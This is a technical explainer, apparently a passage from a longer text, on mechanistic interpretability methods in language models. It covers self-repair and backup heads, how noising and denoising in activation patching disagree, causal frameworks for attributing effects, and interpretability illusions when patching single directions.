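When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

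Across prompts, the compensation was most predictable at attention layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. The compensation was largest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer adds 2 to the logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.6.

Self-repair doesn't explain every disagreement between the two measures. The earliest layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect because later layers use their output.

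### Replacement and reduced erasure

Later attention layers produced only part of the compensation. Many late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the researchers ablated an attention layer that had raised this logit, the late MLPs lowered it less. MLPs accounted for a larger share of the response, and attention for a smaller one, when the ablated layer was late. At layer 23, the layer with the 92% figure, almost all of the response came from reduced erasure.

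McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy networks. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is a later component. In the erasure network, f = −x. In the replacement network, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. The table shows what happens when u = 3 and a researcher sets x to 0.

| Later component | f before | y before | Direct effect | f after | y after | Total effect |
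|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The direct and total effects are the same in both networks, but x plays a different role in each. With erasure, the later component cancels x on every run, so the direct effect overstates how much x matters. The total effect is misleading in the replacement case, because x supplies the whole output unless it is removed and the total effect does not reflect that contribution. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher must also check what the later component contributes in the ordinary run.

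### Single heads on ordinary text

A layer contains many heads, and removing all of them at once is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They measured the logit of the correct next token and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

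If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" tested every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. Removing a head often lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head had directly contributed. The same happened in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, especially in later layers. This self-repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

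Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. For the same head, later changes in the model sometimes restored very little and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that removing the head improved the prediction. One head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that showed no clear relation to the change in the logit, although Rushing and Nanda had expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by assuming that it restores a fixed percentage.

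#### The share due to normalisation

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Only the final normalisation remains. If it divides the residual stream by σ before the ablation and by σ′ afterwards, then

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · change in direct effect

Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so σ/σ′ is greater than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone has restored 0.19 of the 0.5.

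On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, normalisation restored about 30% of that effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average, and they advise treating the result as a rough indication. In places they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the direct effect. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation contributed 30 of those percentage points, normalisation would account for half of the repair.

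#### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced reduced erasure to individual neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that repaired most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

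The neurons responsible for self-repair varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

### Backup heads

The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small contains a well-documented case of replacement. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then identified the eight heads with the strongest direct effects in the altered model as backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and the other two tended to copy "John".

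Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57. They then held the likely backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that these heads could not respond to the removal, and the logit difference fell sharply. This drop is better evidence that the heads' response preserves the answer than the increase in their direct effects, which could have accompanied the recovery without being needed for it.

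Backups are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. Their method removes the known heads first and then looks for components whose effects have grown.

Reduced erasure also contributes to self-repair at the level of heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in Pythia-410M, in an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads (heads that copy information from earlier in the prompt) one after another. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress the copied token suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost disappeared. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the same backup response, so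 the backups were not simply reacting to the loss of that direct input.

#### Why models have backups

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that sets activations to zero at random. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may have contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can function without them.

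Rushing and Nanda consider another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error left in the prediction. If an early head fails to copy the name, the error remains and a later head can correct it. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names, as the hypothesis predicts. But induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis explains self-repair for some heads at most.

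#### Whether backups switch on

An ordinary ablation compares a model only with and without a component, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on after the removal or always responds in proportion to the signal it receives. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore removed a signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer.

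They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart. Let λ be 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the counterpart's value. A later component's contribution E to the right verdict then followed a nearly straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at the halfway point, and the slope γ is the rate at which the contribution changes with the signal. Of 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they offset a loss of the signal, and positive for the other 16. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the values in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

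Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is the release of opposition that was already present. Some of their examples fit this well. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the correct verdict in ordinary runs, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the signal.

But a negative slope does not require opposition in the ordinary run. If own = 2 and γ = −2, the component contributes 0 when λ = 1 and 2 when λ = 0, just as a dormant backup would. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that every backup is really an eraser. The proportions may not hold for components in general, because the researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

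They attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. The 4.5% is a share of the response of selected directions on a single task, and the 30% is a share of a head's direct effect on general text.

### Self-repair within an attention head

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, describe a form of self-repair that needs no later component. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so removing one position's score increases the weight on the others. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at these tokens are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is

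0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

If we remove the first score and hold the other weights fixed, the output falls to 0.5. In the real model, the second token's weight rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. The weight moves to the third token and the output falls to 0 only when we remove both scores.

Gradients also miss the first score. The head's output o changes with a token's score at the rate s(v − o), where s is the token's weight and v is its value. Here that rate is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Edin and colleagues propose spreading the attention weights more evenly when calculating the gradient, so that tokens with different values also affect it.

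In seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the two separate removals added up. The tests covered only cases where redundancy was possible because several positions contributed substantially to the output, so the results do not show how often redundancy occurs across all attention heads.

### What follows for interpreting effects

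A component can be active on an ordinary run and still have a total effect near zero. The name movers in GPT-2 small write the correct name into the residual stream and have some of the largest direct effects in the model, yet the model performs nearly as well without them. If another head copies the name when they are removed, the answer stays the same, so a large direct effect does not show that the output depended on the component.

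Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair does limited harm to circuit research. A researcher looking for a circuit mainly needs to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Even if self-repair hides half their effects, these components may still be easy to identify. The separation is less reliable for components near the cut-off, or on narrow tasks where self-repair is almost complete, as with the name movers.

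Some self-repair may also be more an effect of ablation than part of how the model normally works. Training never exposes a model to ablated states, and the repair due to normalisation looks like a side effect of reducing the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation factor, patching individual paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation.

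Effects along a chain of components can also mislead, because a head can change a later MLP, and the MLP can change the output, without the output depending on the head. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him and ducks. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have lived if there had been no boulder.

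### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied these problems long before language models existed. In a standard example that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either could have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

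If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his, which would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, with the name movers in Suzy's place and the backup heads in Billy's.

Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the preempting component but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete. If the backup were perfect, removing the preempting component would leave the output unchanged, and ablation would miss both. He suggests finding backups by ablating the known components and searching again, and by activating normally inactive components to see whether they can produce the behaviour.

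Overdetermination is harder to find, because the researcher does not know which components to remove together. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, where components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects. Two heads that each add 2 to a logit both have measurable effects, even if either alone would have been enough to produce the right answer. The attention scores that Edin and colleagues studied are closer to overdetermination, since removing either alone can leave the output almost the same.

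### Actual causation

Theories of actual causation ask what caused a particular event, given everything else that happened. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this framework, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed in *Actual Causality* (2016), could help decide which components are responsible for an output. In Halpern's later version of the definition, C is an actual cause of E if three conditions hold:

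1. C and E both happened.
2. Some change to C would have prevented E, if we hold a suitable set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of C satisfies the second condition.

In the preemption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it would not have saved the bottle whatever we held fixed. When both rocks hit together, neither throw passes this test alone, but the pair does, so each throw is part of a cause.

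For a network, the second condition closely resembles a direct effect, which also holds other components at their original values. By this test, the name movers can be a cause of the answer "Mary" if removing them while holding the backup heads at their ordinary outputs changes the answer. Likewise, A is a cause of the output in the small network where B makes up for its loss.

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer for a single run, so a researcher must first decide what counts as the event, such as "Mary" having the highest logit. It also doesn't distinguish replacement from erasure. In the toy network with erasure, the output is 0 with or without x. If we hold f at −3 and set x to 0, the output becomes −3, so x counts as a cause of the output being 0, even though f cancels x on every run.

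Edin and colleagues argue that redundant components deserve credit if they were active in the ordinary run, but that backups which respond only after an ablation do not. They illustrate the first case with Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same time. Both are responsible, even though either shot would have killed him. For the second case, they imagine that Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer later if he had survived the shooting in Sarajevo. We would still not say that cancer helped to kill him in 1914.

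This is reasonable if the question is what produced a given output. But for a researcher who wants to stop the model from producing that output, the backup heads matter as much as the name movers, because removing only the name movers leaves GPT-2 small with about 95% of its original logit difference.

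## Interaction: when an effect depends on the rest of the network

Self-repair is one case of a more general problem, in which the effect of changing a component depends on the state of the others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this dependence "interaction". They show that noising and denoising, the two directions of activation patching, treat it differently, so they can rank the same components very differently.

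### Why every component has a bypass

Later layers receive a head's output only as part of the sum in the residual stream. If h is the head's output and r is the rest of the sum, including the outputs of other heads in the same layer, then the outcome, such as a logit difference, is a function Φ(r, h). Vaidvanathan and colleagues call r the bypass because it carries information from the prompt around the head. For an MLP, the bypass is the residual stream that runs past it.

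Let r and h be the values on the clean prompt, and r′ and h′ the values on the corrupted prompt. Patching the head changes h and leaves the bypass alone:

| Run | Bypass | Head | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Φ(r, h) |
| Noised | Clean | Corrupted | Φ(r, h′) |
| Denoised | Corrupted | Clean | Φ(r′, h) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Φ(r′, h′) |

The two effects are therefore

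noising effect = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′)

denoising effect = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′)

Both formulas give the effect of changing the head from h′ to h, but with the rest of the network in different states. The two effects usually differ because attention, MLPs and normalisation all respond nonlinearly. They would be equal if the later layers only added up their inputs.

A component's direct effect on the logits mostly avoids this problem because, with the normalisation factor σ frozen, the formula (c′ − c)·u / σ contains no other component's output. The gap between noising and denoising comes from later components' responses and changes in σ.

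### The decomposition

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r, h′) + Φ(r′, h′)

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The total effect of changing the prompt from corrupted to clean also includes the natural direct effect, which is what the new prompt does while the head keeps its corrupted value:

total effect = natural direct effect + denoising effect + interaction

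In the earlier worked example, where A = u, B = max(0, u − A) and y = 2A + 2B, let u = 1 be the clean input and u = 0 the corrupted one. Denoising A has an effect of 2, and noising it has an effect of 0 because B rises from 0 to 1 and keeps y at 2. The interaction is therefore 0 − 2 = −2. The natural direct effect around A is 2, so the total effect is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

Heimersheim and Nanda had already described two cases in which noising and denoising disagree, using logic gates. Suppose that A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that a researcher patches A:

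| Output | Denoising effect of A | Noising effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With an AND gate, restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted, and with an OR gate, corrupting A has no effect while B is still clean. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical example of the AND case, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act together against a disease. Neither works without the other, so the direct effect and Pearl's indirect effect are both zero, and the whole benefit comes from the interaction.

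The natural direct effect can also include interaction. In the worked example, the natural direct effect is 2, but the controlled direct effect with A fixed at 1 is 0. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that splits the natural direct effect into the controlled direct effect and a "reference interaction", which is 2 here. The total effect is then 0 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

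#### Two uses of one name

"Natural indirect effect" can mean either of these quantities. Pearl uses it for the denoising effect, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for the noising effect and call the denoising effect "pure". Robins and Greenland called the noising effect the "total indirect effect", which *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) defines so that it and the pure direct effect add up to the total effect. In NLP, Ban and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that Vig and colleagues had measured the pure indirect effect.

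By Vaidvanathan and colleagues' own definitions, interaction is present only in activation patching studies that use noising, although they write that it has been present in every activation patching study. The single-neuron effects that Vig and colleagues reported for gender bias in GPT-2 were denoising effects, so they do not include the interaction term.

The denoising effect depends on the corrupted prompt, just as the noising effect depends on the clean one, so the word "pure" is also misleading in suggesting that the denoising effect belongs to the component alone. If we swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the two effects switch and change sign, but the interaction stays the same. Pearl notes that in a linear system, reversing a change always gives an equal and opposite effect. The noising and denoising effects then agree, and the choice of label does not matter.

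### When the interaction is large

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derive a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M = h − h′ be the change in the component and δ_B = r − r′ the change in its bypass. If the outcome is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of the outcome's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how fast a slope changes. The interaction can therefore be no larger than the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region.

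Suppose r and h each have one coordinate and the outcome is (r + h)², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. Let h change from 0 to 1 and r from 0 to 3. The denoising effect is 1² − 0² = 1 and the noising effect is 4² − 3² = 7. The interaction is the difference, 6, which equals the change in h times the second derivative times the change in r (1 × 2 × 3). If h changed by only 0.5, the interaction would be 3.

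The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small by gradually moving the activations of six heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit from their clean values toward their corrupted ones. The interaction grew in magnitude roughly in proportion to the distance moved. It became more negative for head 9.9, a name mover, and more positive for head 8.6, an S-inhibition head.

The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass does not change between the prompts, or if the effects of changing each add up. Even large changes can therefore produce no interaction if the later layers respond linearly to them.

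Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply this last condition to Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformers, which researchers use to benchmark interpretability methods. They argue that interaction vanishes in these transformers because the models are piecewise affine, meaning they are made of linear pieces joined at kinks. But this follows only if all four runs fall on the same piece. The worked example is also piecewise affine, with a kink at A = u, and its interaction is −2. The researchers did measure very little interaction in Tracr models, so they still have good reason to warn that a method that does well on such a benchmark may fail on a trained model.

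#### How closely the two rankings agree

The researchers ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B by average noising effect and by average denoising effect. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
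| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.989 |
| IOI, symmetric | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A different word for the person | 0.826 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI, unrelated names | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should assign higher probability to endings above 32.

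Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that the rankings agree when the two prompts are close in meaning. The greater-than result shows that this closeness is hard to judge by eye. Its prompts differ only in two digits, about as small an edit as making a noun plural, yet the rankings agree far less. The formula uses distances between activations, which a researcher can measure, and similar wording is only a rough guide to those distances. The largest model tested has only about half a billion parameters, so the correlations could be quite different in current models.

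### Two rankings of the IOI heads

In the IOI task, the disagreement varies with the heads' roles. The table shows average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts, where the corrupted prompt in each pair has three unrelated names. It covers six of the circuit's 26 heads and gives each one's rank among all 144 heads in the model.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
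|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | +0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect because its clean output already favours "Mary", and nothing else in the corrupted run favours either name. Its noising effect, measured by replacing that output in the clean run, is only 0.294. Individually, the eight backup heads account for little of the difference. Corrupting each in turn raises the noising effect of 9.9 by amounts that add up to only about 0.3. Reduced erasure seems to matter more. After the researchers ablated all three name movers, the noising effect of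 head 10.7 went from −1.25 to +0.27, so the head, which normally opposes the right answer, began to support it.

The pattern is reversed for head 8.6, whose signal turns the name movers' attention away from "John". This signal has almost no effect in the corrupted run because the prompt does not contain "Mary", so the name movers have nothing useful to copy. In the clean run, the name movers depend on the signal, and removing it hurts performance more than removing any other single head. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads feed this signal, and denoising misses almost all of them for the same reason.

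The denoising effect varied widely between prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across pairs was larger than its average.

### Interactions within groups

Researchers usually measure heads one at a time and then select or remove a whole set. The single-head effects do not determine what the set will do. For two heads, the effect of noising both is

effect of both = noising effect of the first + noising effect of the second + cross-interaction

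The cross-interaction is how much either head's effect grows when the other is removed. Its sign can be confusing, because redundant components have a negative interaction with their bypass but a positive cross-interaction with each other. In the OR gate, removing A or B alone doesn't change the output and removing both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1.

The early MLPs of GPT-2 small show this kind of redundancy on the greater-than task. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. The two drops add up to 0.891, but ablating both together lowered the score by 1.107, a cross-interaction of +0.216.

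Components that work in sequence have negative interactions. If one head only passes information to a second, removing both does no more damage than removing either one alone. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative cross-interactions, as low as −0.503.

Cross-interactions also explain why ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered the logit difference by only 3.68, while ablating just the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result was not due to a few odd prompts. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. These heads therefore help the model in the first case and push it toward the wrong name in the second.

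### Possible responses

#### Choosing closer prompts

If the two prompts produce similar activations, the interaction shrinks and the choice between noising and denoising matters less. But using a more similar pair also changes what the experiment measures. In Heimersheim and Nanda's IOI examples, one can replace a name but keep the grammar to trace where the model represents the name, or break the repetition to trace how the model detects that a name occurs twice.

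Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the names in IOI prompts, which left a repeated name in both versions. The two rankings nearly matched, but all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, including head 5.5, which had ranked second there with unrelated names. Agreement between the two rankings is therefore not evidence that either is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making narrow changes to find out what each component tracks, then testing the proposed circuit on a wide range of prompts.

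#### Switching or combining estimators

Denoising finds head 9.9 and misses the induction heads, while noising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented example to show how denoising skips earlier steps. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its value comes from the clean run, where the head has already copied "Nobel". Denoising only the head has no effect, since "Peace" is still corrupted.

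A successful restoration does not show that the patched heads could do the task by themselves. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches heads in both directions and treats recovery as an effect of replacement within the full model, not as proof that the patched heads are sufficient on their own.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose building one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They classify a connection found only by noising as part of an AND gate, one found only by denoising as part of an OR gate, and one found by both as a simple addition. In their experiments, OR gates usually joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates joined paths for different functions that the task required.

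The classification depends on where the researcher sets the two cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.2, head 9.9 passes both tests and counts as an addition. With a cut-off of 0.5, it passes only denoising and counts as part of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues recognise that mismatched cut-offs can misclassify additive connections, and introduce a score to detect this. Negative name movers are also hard to classify, since neither gate describes a head that makes the right answer less likely.

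Another option is to divide the interaction among the components using Shapley values. A component's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the components could switch from corrupted to clean. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a head's importance among its queries, keys and values, running the head with each mixture of clean and corrupted parts. For one component and its bypass, the Shapley value is the average of the noising and denoising effects. In the worked example, A and its bypass each receive 1, giving the correct total of 2.

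The average always adds up, but it hides the difference between the two measurements, which is what made them useful. A component with effects of 2 and 0 gets the same score as one with effects of 0 and 2, though the first resembles a redundant name mover and the second an induction head.

#### Patching groups

Joint patching reveals backups and other redundancy that single-component measurements cannot. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

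Choosing which heads to test together is difficult because there are so many possible groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone form about 67 million groups of two or more. Gong and colleagues' method, which first removes the known heads, needs only two runs for each remaining candidate. On the IOI task, the growth in a head's effect after this removal separated backup heads from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

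The method depends heavily on the starting set. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. They also used the method to complete circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, where it did better than adding random heads. Those models had no established list of backups, so this result does not show how many backups the method missed.

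#### Reporting the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prefer to report the interaction as a finding. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015). *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* uses three hypothetical medical examples to give the quantity a practical meaning. In a network, a large interaction means that a component's measured importance depends on the background the researcher tests it against. The extra computation is modest. Measuring both effects for 144 heads takes 290 runs per prompt pair, compared with 146 for noising alone.

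However, a single interaction value is not enough to identify the components responsible. The induction heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions with the rest of the model, but the two groups' cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. A negative interaction is also not enough to identify a backup. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative interactions and resemble name movers, but their effects barely change when the name movers are ablated. Head 11.2 has an interaction of almost zero, but its effect goes from −0.36 to +0.24 after the same ablation.

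Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the role of each head, partly by removing groups of heads. For most tasks in larger models, nobody has done this work.

### Ranking components by importance

A ranking by noising effect is useful for predicting which single replacement would most harm the model on the clean prompt, while a ranking by denoising effect is useful for finding activations that can carry the answer into a run that lacks it. Head 9.6 ranks 142nd by noising effect and second by denoising effect, so calling it important or unimportant without naming the test would be misleading.

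Neither list is reliable for choosing a set of components. If two heads are perfect substitutes, both have a noising effect of zero, so a researcher who discards low-ranked heads will discard both, although the model needs one of them. If two heads are useful only together, both have a denoising effect of zero, and ranking by that effect leads to the same mistake. Measuring both effects catches these cases when the components change between the chosen prompts, but a backup that is inactive in both runs will still score zero on both lists.

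## From a component to a concept: what an intervention changes

Suppose BERT must fill the gap in "The boy with the keys ___ the door". A researcher changes the activation vector at the gap until a probe labels the subject as plural, and the model switches from "opens" to "open". This shows that changing the vector changes the verb, but it doesn't establish that BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb. The edit may also have changed the vector's information about "keys", or it may have produced a vector that no sentence produces and that later layers process in an unusual way.

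An effect on the output supports a claim about a concept only under further conditions:

- On ordinary inputs, the part of the activation that the researcher changes varies with the concept, and later layers respond to that variation.
- The intervention changes the concept fully and leaves alone any other property that affects the output.
- The change reaches the output by a route that the model also uses on ordinary inputs.

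These are identification assumptions, and even a very large effect does not show that they hold.

### Patching a single direction

A component usually carries several properties at once, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. If v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

patched = target + (v·source − v·target)v

where the target is the activation in the current run and the source is the activation from the other prompt. Everything at right angles to v keeps its original value.

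Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect without touching the route that the model normally uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output y through three hidden coordinates:

c = x

d = 0

e = x

y = 2d + e

Coordinate e does all the work. Coordinate c tracks x, but the output does not depend on it. Coordinate d would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Now patch from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1:

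| Patched | (c, d, e) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| e | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| c | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| d | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| c and d together | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 in the plane of c and d | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

In the last row, v·source is 1/√2 and v·target is −1/√2. The patch therefore adds √2·v = (1, 1), which moves (c, d) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The difference in c determines the size of the change, which affects the output through d.

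This direction passes both of the usual tests. Its reading predicts x perfectly, and patching it changes the output just as changing x would. But patching c and d together has no effect, because d then keeps its ordinary value of 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which produce a position signal, and the name movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP.

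They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, to find a direction for name position. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output the way changing a chosen variable should. They ran it once on the MLP's hidden activations and once on the residual stream after layer 8.

A matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space map to zero. A change confined to this null space cannot affect the output, so it corresponds to c in the small network. The residual stream has no such null space, so there they used the directions that the three name movers' queries ignore.

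The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the model tends to give the wrong name a higher logit.

| Patched | Reduction, MLP | Predictions flipped, MLP | Reduction, residual stream | Predictions flipped, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
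| DAS direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, replacing the activation along one direction removes almost half of the logit difference, although replacing the whole activation slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect disappears without its null-space part, which cannot reach the output. In the residual stream, the direction's effect barely depends on its null-space part. That direction is also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions).

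The test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts, so DAS had not simply overfitted to its training examples. Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence about what the MLP has learned.

They expect the pattern in most MLPs between two communicating components. The MLP's output matrix can usually write to any direction in the residual stream, so some combination of hidden activations would imitate the signal if it became active. This combination is d. The signal also passes through the MLP's input, and the hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, so a probe can usually still recover the signal from the output matrix's null space, which provides c.

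#### Editing facts

Makelov and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 XL. They patched directions in its MLPs to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches worked in many layers, but the effect vanished when they removed the null-space part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had little effect.

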